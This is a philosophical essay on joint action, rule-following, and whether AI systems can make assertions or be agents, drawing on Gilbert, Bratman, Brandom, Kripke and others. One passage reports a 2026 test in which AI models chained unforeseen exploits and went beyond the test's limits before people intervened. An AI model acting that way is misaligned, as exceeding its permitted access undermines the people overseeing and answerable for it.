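Margaret Gilbert begins with what people who act together think they owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he keep going and to rebuke him for stopping, although a gentler approach might be wiser. A bystander who sees him stop isn't obviously in that position. José also needs Marta's agreement to go home, unless they understood from the start that they would walk together only for as long as it suited them both.

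Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. Two people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other and both know this. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. Marta can make demands on José because she made the commitment he is ignoring with him. By Gilbert's definition, people act together if and only if they are jointly committed to endorse some goal "as a body" and each acts in light of that commitment in order to promote the goal. Endorsing a goal as a body means behaving together, as far as possible, like a single person who has that goal. If Sam and Ruth have agreed on a single coat of paint and Sam has just painted a wall, Ruth shouldn't paint it again.

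On this account, if Sam packs up his brushes on the second day and says he has lost interest, he has failed to give Ruth something he owed her. On Bratman's account, he may be irrational, and if he let her rely on him he has probably broken a moral obligation, but that obligation comes from ordinary morality and isn't part of what it is to paint together.

Bratman supports his view with cases in which people seem to act together but owe each other nothing. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, sing a duet after each has told the other that neither is obliged to continue. One person forces another to take part. Several people carry out ethnic cleansing, and one of them insists that another may not leave without his permission. Bratman thinks such demands are sometimes "bluff", a term he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Gilbert replies that the obligations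 she means are not moral. In her view, a pillager can have the standing to rebuke a lazy fellow pillager even though both ought to go home at once.

*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (Gilbert, 2022), a reply to Bratman, describes a customer called Dee who wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures with interlocking intentions. Dee worries that anyone can change a personal intention at will, so one of them might lose interest halfway up the steps. The firm offers to add a moral sense, but can't guarantee that the creatures will keep it. Dee buys the Gilbert firm's creatures, which understand that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone and that they owe it to one another to do their parts.

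Dee's worry is reasonable, but a creature that knows it owes its part can also put the table down; understanding the commitment only makes this less likely. A commitment may also explain less than Gilbert hopes. She holds that reaching the bank could still be Marta and José's collective goal even if Marta secretly planned to start a quarrel halfway and José planned to complain about his knee. Perhaps each could still rebuke the other for stopping. But if neither wants to get there, something besides the goal must explain why they are walking in step.

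The two theories seem to be best at different things. Bratman's explains how Ruth and Sam can paint a house without painting over each other's work, and it allows them to do so without having claims on each other. Gilbert's describes what they can hold each other to, which matters more for partnership. Her theory adds one new concept, joint commitment, which she defends partly by arguing that we need it anyway to understand agreements and collective beliefs. Smith (2015) also questions whether Bratman's theory is the more economical of the two.

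### The convoy

Computer scientists faced a similar problem. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) contrast ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate but do nothing as a team, with a convoy. In the convoy, one driver leads and another follows until he knows his own way home. On roughly the model used by Tuomela and Miller, and by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

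Such a convoy can easily break up. The leader may realise that he doesn't know where the follower lives. A rational agent drops a goal it believes is impossible, so nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving the follower puzzled. Or the follower may recognise the road and pull over to admire the view. A misunderstanding can also separate them. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may wrongly conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Even with a considerate leader, the follower might be afraid to stop in case the leader misunderstands.

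To repair this, Levesque and his co-authors start with a single agent's persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to bring about p if it believes p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will go on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that its reason for wanting p (call it q) no longer holds. The obvious extension to a team, replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout, fails when one member privately discovers that p is impossible. That member then has to give up the goal, although the team doesn't yet mutually believe that p is impossible.

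They therefore define a weaker state that survives private discoveries. One agent has a *weak goal* to bring about p, relative to another agent, in any of three cases:

- it doesn't believe p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- it believes p is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually;
- it believes p can never be true, and wants the two of them to believe *this* mutually.

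Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* to bring about p, for reason q, if all of the following hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has at least a weak goal to bring about p until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

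Levesque and colleagues prove that when either party privately comes to believe that a joint goal is achieved or impossible, a commitment to tell the other replaces the commitment to achieve it. In the convoy, the goal is for the leader to guide the follower until the follower knows his way. When the follower recognises the road, he no longer has any reason to follow. But the leader doesn't know this, so the follower now aims to make it known to both of them, and he flashes his lights. If the leader discovers that he is lost, he stops and says so. If the follower merely disappears from the mirror, the leader can't take this as permission to leave, because the follower hasn't signalled.

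The same applies to painting the house. If Sam finds that the boards at the back are too rotten to hold paint, he can't go on trying to get the house painted, but he has to tell Ruth, who is still working at the front, before he goes indoors. Ruth can rationally keep painting even if she has begun to wonder what he is doing, because she can rely on him to tell her if she is wasting her time.

A joint *intention* also requires the parties to mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it. This is why teammates say "ready" before lifting something and "uh-huh" while they work. The theory also explains why contracts normally require something that one party can show the other. Hiring someone merely to think about a problem would be strange, since the client could never tell that the work was finished.

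The definition refers only to what each party believes and wants, and how these states change, so a program can meet it if it can have states that play those roles. The 1990 paper doesn't explore how to build such a program, although its masculine pronouns also cover robots, according to a footnote. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) develops the convoy example further, and *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork* (Hoffman, 2003) describes implementation as the goal of their analysis. Peter Stone's course slides give a plain-language version of the definition, in which a member who finds that the goal has become irrelevant must also want the team to know. Grosz's SharedPlans model later added commitment to the joint activity, and it allows for agents that know only part of how to carry out the activity or that contract some of the work out to others.

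Mutual belief has infinitely many levels, so programmers have to simplify. They may have an agent treat a fact as mutually believed when the agent believes that every team member believes it. The original theory also makes generous assumptions, including that agents know their own beliefs and goals perfectly and can always reach mutual belief eventually. Any suspicion between the parties prevents a joint persistent goal. Even if Ruth only believes that Sam suspects her, they don't mutually believe that both want the house painted.

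Still, this kind of teamwork requires more than the message-passing that Wooldridge and Jennings counted as social ability, because each party has to keep the other informed even after it has stopped pursuing the goal itself. If the conference software detected that the main hall had burned down, it could stop trying to book the hall, but it would have to keep trying to reach the lecturer until she knew.

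The theory doesn't include the kind of claim that interests Gilbert, though. Its third condition concerns the future. If Sam loses interest and leaves before he and Ruth mutually believe any of the three things that could release them, the condition was never met, so they never had a joint persistent goal. For Gilbert, they had a joint commitment and Sam broke it. A definition on which nobody can break a joint commitment may be good enough for designing a reliable teammate, but it can't explain what the teammate owes us when it fails.

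### Does joint action presuppose agents?

Bratman's account implies that individual agents come first. Ruth and Sam share an intention because each has ordinary intentions, and only something that is already an agent can have those. Painting the house together therefore can't be what makes either of them an agent. Bratman also accepts that there may be planning agents who are good at strategy but can't share intentions. In his 2014 lecture, he mentions the great apes as a possible example, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello. If such agents are possible, being a planning agent doesn't require the capacity for joint action.

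On Bratman's account, a planner can easily acquire the capacity for joint action. A planner needs no new kind of attitude, only plans about what *we* do that take account of the other person's plans, and circumstances in which both can rely on each other. Someone who can already discuss reasons and understand what other people intend has nearly everything required. The capacity for joint action would then almost always accompany person-level agency without being part of it. The hermit could paint a house with the lost walker, but on Bratman's view that ability isn't what makes her an agent.

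A social theorist can object that Bratman's account of joint action is circular. His first condition is that each person intends that "we paint the house". If this means that we paint it *together*, in the sense that distinguishes Ruth and Sam from the decorators, he has explained acting together in terms of acting together. The word "we" may raise the same problem, if it already refers to a group of people who share intentions.

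Bratman replies that we can describe the activity neutrally. In one sense, the two decorators also paint a house between them, and Ruth and Sam need only intend that they paint it in that sense. The other conditions turn this into joint action. Likewise, "we" can simply mean Ruth and Sam, or whoever is in this part of the park.

The reply works for painting, but some activities have no neutral version. Two people can't have a conversation by each talking separately and keeping out of the other's way. Stoutland (2008) complains that philosophers show an individualist bias in preferring examples such as painting houses and moving pianos, which individuals could at least conceivably do alone. Bratman's answer, which he takes from Christopher Kutz, is that people can first share intentions about neutral activities. This gives them an idea of sharing intentions, which they can then use in intending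 to have a conversation.

The definition is then no longer circular, provided that the first step doesn't already depend on conversation. But this only shows how someone *could* get from individual planning to conversation. We would have to study children to find out whether people actually learn these things in that order. And if thinking about a plan at all required a language learned from others, the later steps would have to come before the first.

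*Do the alternatives put the "we" first?* In Searle's theory, we-intentions are as basic as individual ones, but this doesn't make them necessary for agency. A creature can have one basic capacity without another, such as sight without hearing. Searle also places the capacity to cooperate entirely inside the individual, since even someone who hallucinates a partner has it. That would suit a social theorist who thinks a perfect copy of the hermit could cooperate as well as she can. But it wouldn't show that the hermit needs this capacity to mend her roof on purpose.

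Tuomela's later theory requires more of the participants, who have to treat the group's reasons as reasons for themselves. Full partnership may require this, but people can act for their own reasons before they adopt the group's. To support the claim that groups come before individual agents, Tuomela would also have to argue that individual reasons depend on group reasons.

Gilbert comes closest to making the "we" basic, because she holds that a joint commitment can't be reduced to personal ones. But people form joint commitments by expressing their readiness, and only an agent can express something on purpose. Critics have also objected that her account is circular. If the expressions have to fit together, the parties already seem to be acting jointly when they make them, which would require an earlier joint commitment. If the expressions are separate acts, individual agency comes first.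 Joint commitment then puts these agents in a new relation, in which each has claims on the other. This supports the view that partnership requires being answerable to others, but not the view that acting requires it.

Unlike Searle and Tuomela, Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that a group has a mind of its own only if its members have plural self-awareness, an awareness of themselves as *us*. This might mean that Ruth and Sam don't first notice two separate intentions and then fit them together. But a general claim about agency would also require showing that awareness of oneself as an *I* depends on awareness of oneself as part of an *us*.

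*Group agents.* In one kind of case, cooperation plausibly does create an agent, the group itself. Philip Pettit argues for this using cases in which a group reaches a conclusion that few or none of its members hold. In one such case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three colleagues at a Chicago airport must decide whether to take the train into town. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

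| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second colleague | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third colleague | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the final question, they stay off the train, although each premise for taking it has majority support. If they let their votes on the premises decide, they take the train, although none of them thinks they should. Pettit thinks a group that regularly reasons in the second way can have a mind of its own. An opponent can reply that the three colleagues simply intend to keep their collective decisions consistent, so we need no further mind to explain what happens.

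Bratman wouldn't count Ruth and Sam as an agent of this kind. They may jointly cause the house to be painted, but something that intends needs a fairly rich set of other attitudes, and a pair who share one plan for June has hardly any. Even if Pettit is right, his groups depend on members who can already judge and vote. Cooperation therefore forms new agents from existing ones, which leaves open how the first agents arose.

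All these theories may require too much of the participants. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) observe that four decades of research have mostly explained joint action by special states of the agents. They propose a notion of collective goals that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. On an account like theirs, simpler creatures, and perhaps machines, might be able to act jointly. This would mean that the capacity for joint action is more widespread, but it wouldn't show that agency depends on it.

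Bratman's argument leaves open whether individual planning itself depends on other people. He shows how planning agents can come to act jointly, and argues that this is the best explanation of how human beings do it. But he starts with agents who are already subject to requirements of consistency and coherence, and he assumes that it matters whether they meet them. If nobody could be subject to such requirements without other people who could correct them, planning agents would already be social, even if Bratman is right about how they come to act jointly. A social theorist who wants to reverse his order of explanation therefore has to show that Ruth, alone in March with nobody to help her, couldn't even plan to paint her own house unless she were able to answer to someone else.

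## Do reasons and commitments depend on a practice shared with others?

If Ruth has forgotten to hire scaffolding by June, she has made a mistake by the standard of her own plan. A social theorist can argue that if other people couldn't correct her, this would just be something Ruth did, not a mistake.

1. To act for a reason is to be answerable to a standard. Ruth hires scaffolding because she can't reach the gable without it, and this can be a good reason or a bad one.
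2. A standard requires a difference between being right and seeming right. If whatever seemed right to Ruth were right, her plan wouldn't require anything of her.
3. That difference requires a practice shared with others, who can find her wrong when she thinks she is right.
4. So acting for reasons requires others.

The first two steps are fairly safe if they concern only person-level agency. But "answerable" in the first step should mean only what it means when we say that a sum is answerable to the facts of arithmetic. If it already meant answerable *to somebody*, the conclusion would follow by definition. Read in the weaker sense, the argument depends almost entirely on the third step.

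### Kripke's strange sum

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation, writing the sign S each time he has it. As the computer scientist Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication*, Wittgenstein thinks S couldn't have a meaning because a meaningful word needs criteria of correct use that people could in principle check within a shared practice. The diarist writes S whenever a sensation strikes him as the same one, and nothing could show that he was wrong.

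In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke finds the diarist's difficulty even in ordinary arithmetic, which doesn't involve private sensations. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5.

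This suggestion is silly, but it is hard to find the fact about you that refutes it, because your past answers fit both rules. Even if you told yourself that adding means counting two heaps together, the sceptic can give "counting" an equally odd meaning. You were certainly disposed to answer 125, but that only predicts what you will say and doesn't show that you ought to say it. You are also disposed to slip when you add long columns of figures, and those slips aren't correct answers to some other sum.

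Kripke concludes that no fact about you, considered alone, makes it true that you meant plus. He asks instead when people may say that someone means plus. A teacher says it of a pupil whose answers agree with the teacher's often enough, and takes it back if the pupil starts answering 5. The pupil can be confident and still wrong because others can disagree with her. Without them, she would have only her own inclination to go by. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein meant this, but philosophers also discuss the argument in its own right.

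### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. When Ruth thinks "that's a wasp", the wasp caused her thought, but so did the light travelling from it and the pattern on her retina. A creature that had always been alone and flinched at wasps would be responding to all of these. Davidson thinks nothing would single out the wasp as what the creature was thinking about.

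Now suppose Sam flinches at the same wasp, and each of them notices the other flinching. The causal chains behind their reactions meet at the wasp. Davidson called this triangulation, because the two people and the object form a triangle. It also allows for error. If Ruth flinches and Sam, who usually does the same, goes on painting, she can compare her reaction with his, and may look again and see a floating seed. Davidson held that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be false, and that we could get this idea only by communicating with another person. Two animals could react to each other and to a third thing without having this idea, so thought requires language as well as triangulation.

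But Ruth can find where two causal chains meet without Sam's help. She can hear the wasp as well as see it, and she can look at it from another side. Her needs also help pick out the wasp, rather than the pattern on her retina, as what she is reacting to, because only the wasp can sting her. Davidson can answer that this gives her an object to react to, but not the idea of being wrong about it. Still, someone who sees a wasp, swats it and finds a seed in her hand seems to have what she needs to form that idea. To deny this, Davidson has to rely on his claim that only communication could supply that idea, which is the point in dispute.

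His version also makes a person's past essential. Davidson accepted that an exact copy of himself, formed when lightning struck a swamp, would have no thoughts at first, because its words would have no history connecting them with things. The copy of the hermit that forms by chance this morning would likewise have no reason to mend the roof, even though it would mend it as well as she does. A social theorist who thinks agency depends on the *ability* to cooperate, and so wants to count the copy as an agent, can't use Davidson's argument as it stands.

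### Keeping score on Sam

Robert Brandom, like Davidson, centres his account of norms on two people rather than a community. In *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, Marchettoni (2014) recounts Brandom's complaint that theorists who appeal to the community tend to treat it as a person. It is unclear how a whole community could approve or disapprove of anything, and universal agreement is too much to ask. Appealing to experts instead can't explain where norms come from, because an expert is someone with a certain authority, and authority is itself normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do or may do.

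Brandom also rejects two simpler accounts of rules. If following a rule always meant consulting an explicit instruction, we would need another instruction for applying the first, and so on without end. If it only meant behaving in a regular way, Kripke's sceptical problem would return, since any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Brandom starts instead from how people treat one another's words and actions as correct or incorrect.

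On his account, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Others can ask the speaker to justify it, and the speaker is entitled to it if able to do so, or if nobody has good grounds for asking. Each listener keeps score of the speaker's commitments and entitlements.

| What happens | What Ruth takes Sam to be committed to | Does she take him to be entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam says, "This paint is oil-based." | The paint is oil-based, it isn't water-based, and water won't clean the brushes. | Yes, since she sees no reason to doubt him. |
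| He starts rinsing a brush under the tap, and she asks why. | The same, but his action conflicts with it. | Yes, but he must stop rinsing or withdraw what he said. |
| He stops. She asks how he knows what the paint is, and he points to the label on the lid. She remembers that she swapped the lids yesterday. | The same, and also that the lid belongs to the tin. | No. |
| She tells him, and he says, "Then I take it back." | Nothing about what kind of paint it is. | There is nothing left to be entitled to. |

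Ruth counts Sam as committed to a claim about cleaning brushes because that claim follows from what he said, even though he didn't mention brushes and may not have thought about them. In Brandom's theory, the meaning of a claim consists in links like these to other claims and to actions. Sparrow and Flenady retell his example in *The Testimony Gap* (2025), in which a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child hasn't understood the words, because they don't lead the child to grab a favourite toy and flee.

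When Ruth remembers the lids, she distinguishes what Sam thinks he is entitled to from what he is actually entitled to. This looks like the difference between seeming right and being right. But Ruth can be wrong too. Sam also keeps score on her, and he may remember that he swapped the lids back this morning. Neither person's score is authoritative. For Brandom, the idea of an objective fact comes from this practice, in which everyone distinguishes how things are from how others take them to be, and others judge everyone's views in the same way.

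The exchange would have gone the same way if Ruth and Sam had been enemies. Opposing barristers keep track of each other's commitments at least as closely as two people painting a house together. Brandom's theory therefore supports the claim that acting for reasons requires being answerable to others, but people can be answerable to each other without being partners. They may not even need to act jointly, unless arguing is itself a joint action.

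### Alone since infancy

The philosopher A. J. Ayer tested the private language argument by imagining a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since infancy. Daniel Defoe's Crusoe learned to speak and count among other people, so he can't serve as a counterexample. Ayer saw no reason why his own Crusoe couldn't invent names for the birds and plants around him.

Suppose this Crusoe cuts a notch in a post every morning and makes every seventh notch long. One day he counts back and finds seven short notches in a row. He looks annoyed, lengthens the last of them, and from then on moves a pebble each morning to keep count. We would naturally say that he had a rule, broke it by accident and corrected his mistake. When he cut the seventh notch, it seemed correct to him, but it wasn't. His notches differ from the entries in Wittgenstein's diary because anyone who landed on the island could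 check them, even if nobody ever does.

Kripke allows that someone physically alone can follow a rule. In his view, when we say that Crusoe is following one, we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him. Kripke does deny that an individual *considered* in isolation can follow a rule, whether or not that individual lives on an island.

This gives the natural verdict about Crusoe, but in a strange way, because nothing on the island changes when we take him into our community. Either he was already following a rule and we have only described him, or our conversation turned his scratches into mistakes and corrections from thousands of miles away. Dennett's critics similarly complained that the light switch seemed to become an agent when someone found it useful to describe it as one.

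Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that a community is no better placed than an individual. Its members have together added only finitely many numbers, and they also make mistakes. If a sceptic asks what makes it true that they all mean plus rather than quus, they can't point to their agreement on past sums, because those sums fit both rules. If they now agree on 125, this shows only that 125 seems right to everyone. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. We can ask what makes Ruth faithful today to a rule she adopted yesterday, just as we can ask what makes Sam faithful to the rule Ruth follows. If people's habit of correcting one another answers the question about Sam, Crusoe's habit of checking his own notches may answer the question about Ruth.

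A social theorist could say that Crusoe's checks aren't independent enough. If he ties a bad knot in his raft, he will find out at sea. But nothing in nature can show him whether the long notch belongs on the seventh day or the eighth, because that depends on his own rule, which he can change whenever he likes. If he had promised Friday a feast on every seventh day, Friday could hold him to that when Crusoe would rather wait another day.

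This is a good argument about commitments to other people. Crusoe can't owe anyone a feast, and if he can release himself from a rule at will, the rule doesn't bind him the way a promise binds Sam. The argument is much weaker when applied to reasons, because someone who is free to change a rule can still break it before changing it. The hermit regrets the days when she doesn't read for two hours, even though nobody could object if she dropped the rule.

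### What a honking driver adds

Brandom's account faces a difficulty even in a community of many people. He distinguishes normative attitudes, such as Ruth's treating Sam as committed, from normative statuses, such as Sam's being committed, and says that the attitudes create the statuses. Marchettoni argues that on this account the attitudes are only dispositions to react and do not produce norms.

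His example is a stream of drivers who honk at behaviour they disapprove of. We could list what makes each driver honk. One honks whenever somebody tries to overtake her, and another may honk at people who brake suddenly. The complete list would cover every assessment these drivers make of one another without using words such as "wrong" or "ought".

Brandom thinks such a list can't always be made, because some penalties consist only in a change of status, such as losing a permission, and we seem to need normative words to describe them. Marchettoni answers with an imaginary community. A member who neglects a task from one set receives a task from a second set. If she neglects that too, she receives one from a third, and she suffers an outright punishment only after further neglect. An observer could describe everyone in terms of first-order and second-order dispositions. First-order dispositions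 govern how people carry out tasks and treat one another. Second-order dispositions change the first-order ones in response to what others have done. Losing a permission is then just a change in other people's dispositions towards you.

The description leaves out any rule that the members share. If one driver honks at overtaking and another doesn't, no further fact settles whether overtaking is wrong. Marchettoni concludes that Brandom's account has no room for objective norms that different people share. It avoids the puzzle about following rules only because it leaves no rules to follow. Although Brandom promised to derive meaning from social life, his speakers remain individuals whose behaviour we can explain one by one.

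A defender of Brandom can reply that the list leaves out what makes a honk an assessment, since a driver who falls asleep on the horn isn't criticising anybody. Brandom also thinks any adequate description of these practices must use normative words, and he never claimed to build norms out of anything non-normative. But then scorekeeping describes how people who already grasp the difference between being right and seeming right apply it to one another, without explaining where that difference comes from.

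The third step of the argument needs more than this. If dispositions to assess and adjust are enough for norms, Crusoe can have norms on his own, since he can assess and adjust his notches. If they aren't enough, it is hard to see how adding a second person with the same kind of dispositions would help. A social theorist can still say that assessing a person differs in kind from assessing a notch, because the person can answer back. That is true, and we may well all have learned to reason through such exchanges. But it shows only that arguing with someone requires another person, and Crusoe can assess his notches without arguing with anyone.

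The functional theorist can therefore deny that acting for reasons requires others. There is a stronger case that others are needed for commitments that give somebody a claim on the agent, and for the social skills of person-level agency, such as answering a challenge. But a solitary planner might weigh reasons without ever having used those skills.

### Machines that give reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom builds, said that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Some philosophers who accept this picture hold that AI systems only seem to have entered that space. People use a system's outputs as premises, as if it had told them something, but the system can't commit itself to justifying them. It is therefore a very sophisticated tool, though users who can't check how it reached a result may be unable to justify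 relying on it.

Marchettoni's 2014 paper had suggested a different conclusion. If assessing others only requires the right dispositions, we can describe each disposition as a function from situations to behaviour, and a computer can in principle carry out anything that reduces to a series of steps. Brandom doubted that reasoning reduces in this way, because changing one belief can affect how any other belief bears on the rest, so a reasoner has to know what to ignore. He contrasted algorithms with training, in which a trainer's responses to what a trainee does change the trainee's dispositions. Marchettoni saw no reason why training couldn't also be broken into steps, though he granted that the practical obstacles might be almost insurmountable.

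*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) applies Brandom's theory to today's deep neural networks and argues that their extreme complexity doesn't disqualify systems built on them from being rational agents. In Marchettoni's view, a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can justify what it says and ask others to do the same.

Suppose the conference system tells the lecturer that the main hall is free on Friday. When she asks how it knows, it cites the university's booking page. She points out that the page shows last year's bookings. The system withdraws the claim, finds the current page, and moves the Friday session to a smaller room. It has made the same moves as Sam, including changing what it was about to do.

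Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he considers this a simulation of assertion. People learn a language from others who hold them to what they say, whereas a language model learns which words tend to follow which. Further training with human feedback adds some correction, but in Sambrotta's view the model still only conforms to patterns and doesn't respond to norms as norms.

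Following a rule is different from conforming to a pattern, but a description of a system's training can't show which of these the system does. Marchettoni describes honking drivers entirely in terms of what triggers what, and we don't conclude that the drivers only simulate disapproval. A neuroscientist's account of Sam would also leave out norms. If a low-level description without norms doesn't count against Sam, we need some other reason to think it counts against the software.

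Another suggestion is that the software asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does. Sambrotta sets this aside because it is usually unclear whom a chatbot would be speaking for in an ordinary conversation. It is clearer with the conference system, which writes in the lecturer's name, and with authority the lecturer has given it, when it tells a speaker that her hotel room is booked. If there is no room, the speaker can complain to the lecturer. The commitment is therefore the lecturer's, whether or not the software understands what it wrote.

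### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady make responsibility the decisive issue. Most philosophers who have considered the question deny that anyone can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. If Brandom is right that asserting is something we do and are responsible for, a machine that can't be responsible can't assert anything. Its statements then aren't testimony, and by themselves they give us no reason to believe them. Writers on AI often worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is properly to blame. Sparrow and Flenady add a "testimony gap", in which nobody is responsible for an apparent claim that a machine produces.

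Brandom's parrot illustrates the difference between a claim and a mere signal. It reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, so the parrot can serve as a measuring instrument, as a photocell can. But it hasn't made a claim, because it hasn't committed itself to the thing's being coloured or to its not being green.

A person can fill the gap for a time by vouching for the machine. If the lecturer has used the booking tool for years and tells her colleagues it is dependable, they may rely on its outputs because they are relying on her. Sparrow and Flenady think this happens almost everywhere, which is why we seldom notice the gap. Whether someone is fit to vouch depends on her record and her standing among people who can judge it, and they can always revise their verdict in light of later experience. If the tool turns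 out to be wrong, "the machine said so" is an excuse and not a justification. An institution may also unjustly hold someone to account for outputs she had no means of checking.

This seems sound as advice about whom to question when a machine gets something wrong. The argument that machines can't assert is less secure, because it uses "responsible" in two senses. Moral responsibility, as Sparrow and Flenady understand it, requires that we can imagine the party feeling remorse and deserving punishment. Brandom's scorekeeping requires a speaker to justify what he has said or take it back. An eight-year-old who reports that the bus has gone can do this, though we wouldn't hold her fully morally responsible for much. If Brandom's kind of responsibility is enough for assertion, machines' lack of moral responsibility doesn't show that they can't assert.

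Sparrow and Flenady also observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red traffic light, which they take to bear on whether it has the concept of red at all. This was a fair point about a program that only produced text, but self-driving cars do stop at red lights, and the conference system acts on what it has concluded about the hall. Such systems can pass much of the test that the two-year-old failed. On this view, though, nobody can yet hold them responsible for failing to stop.

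### A test that no behaviour can pass

Fenoglio holds that when someone uses a language model, only humans engage in normative activity. Only the human enforces standards of correctness, only humans are responsible for what follows, and an output counts for something only if a human takes it up. Fenoglio says these three conditions hold however capable the system becomes, although they are easier to forget when it is more capable.

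Fenoglio applies this to AI agents as well. During a test in July 2026, models pursuing a narrow aim chained together exploits nobody had foreseen and went beyond the test's limits before anyone stepped in. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution rather than autonomy. People had set the objective and the permissions and answered for the result. If two systems exchange messages that no human reads or acts on, the exchange may have effects, but it doesn't count as communication in his framework.

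Fenoglio argues that better behaviour would not change the verdict, because "the criterion is not behavioral but positional". On his account, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. No performance by the system could show that it has such a place, though he leaves open whether future institutions might give it one.

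Sparrow and Flenady also say that no amount of behaviour would be enough, but they are talking about feelings. They say we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and tone of voice, and machines lack the kind of expressive body this requires. They add that their main argument doesn't depend on this diagnosis. But a person's expression and conduct often do settle whether she is sorry, so the claim that nothing similar could ever count in favour of a machine needs a reason that goes beyond how machines look at present.

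Fenoglio's reason is better, because some statuses are positional. However well a woman keeps a club's accounts, she isn't its treasurer until the members elect her. If being committed is like being treasurer, the criterion isn't defective just because behaviour can't satisfy it. The criterion also helps us avoid being impressed by fluency, which is useful when the systems learned from human writing how people sound when they mean what they say.

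But club members look for a treasurer who can add. Likewise, we begin to hold children to what they say when they show that they can keep track of it. A criterion based only on the position can't explain why we give it to children and not to parrots. The explanation has to include what children can do, and behaviour is our main evidence for that.

It is also less surprising that capability makes no difference. The result isn't specific to machines, since no newborn, however gifted, could enter the practice on its own either. Other people have to start treating it as answerable. And if new institutions could put an AI system in the right position, its present exclusion depends partly on our institutions, which can change while the software stays the same. Brandom later described this kind of standing using Hegel's account of recognition, in which each party confers it on the other.

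Fenoglio's test, which requires a position in someone's practice, goes too far in the case of the lifelong Crusoe. He has none, so by this test his notches have no more standing than messages that two programs exchange and nobody reads. But if we think he corrected a mistake when he lengthened the notch, we accept that someone can be right or wrong without such a position. We can still accept the test for promises and other commitments that give somebody a claim, since Crusoe has nobody to make them to.

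It makes sense to ask separately about the conference system's ability and its position. The lecturer can test its ability by challenging what it tells her, as she did with the out-of-date booking page, and by checking whether it still acts on claims it has withdrawn. She should do this many times and with unfamiliar cases, because a single good exchange could be luck or imitation. To find out who is committed when the system tells a speaker that their room is booked, the lecturer would do better to read her contract with the company that sold it.

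## Does an agent have to be recognised by others?

Some philosophers influenced by G. W. F. Hegel think you are fully an agent only if others recognise you as one and you recognise them. They see being an agent as a position like that of a club's treasurer, which skill alone cannot secure. If they are right, Crusoe's skill at correcting his notches is not enough to make him fully an agent, and neither is the conference system's skill at defending what it says.

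To recognise someone in Hegel's sense is to identify them, accept that they have a certain standing, and treat them accordingly. A witness who picks a man out of a police line-up has only identified him.

### The master and the bondsman

Hegel developed an idea from J. G. Fichte, who thought we become conscious of our own freedom only when another person's words or actions summon us to respond (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Recognition*). If someone asks a girl to help carry a basket, she has to understand that a person chose to make the request, and she can then see that her answer is also up to her.

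In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two self-conscious beings meet and fight. Each is certain that it is more than a thing, but so far this is only its own opinion, so it wants the other to confirm it. Neither yet sees the other as more than a living creature. Each therefore tries to prove that it isn't tied to mere life by risking its own life in an attempt to kill the other.

If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise him. If one gives in to save his life, he becomes the bondsman (some translators write "slave") and the other his master. The bondsman now recognises the master, who doesn't recognise him in return.

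In Hegel's account, the master's victory over the bondsman doesn't give him what he wanted, which was confirmation from someone whose opinion counts. He regards the bondsman as a creature who preferred survival to freedom. A cook who believes her customers can't taste anything learns nothing about her cooking from their compliments. To get that confirmation, the master would have to accept the bondsman as competent to judge him, which means recognising him. So recognition satisfies either of them only if it is mutual, and Hegel thought mutual recognition required institutions that secure everyone's rights.

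Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, gives a version of the argument that depends less on competence. If the master sees the bondsman only as a means, he will expect the bondsman to see him only as the person whose orders he has to carry out. But the master wanted someone to see him as the individual he is. The bondsman may see much more in him, but the master can't benefit from this, because his own view of the bondsman rules it out.

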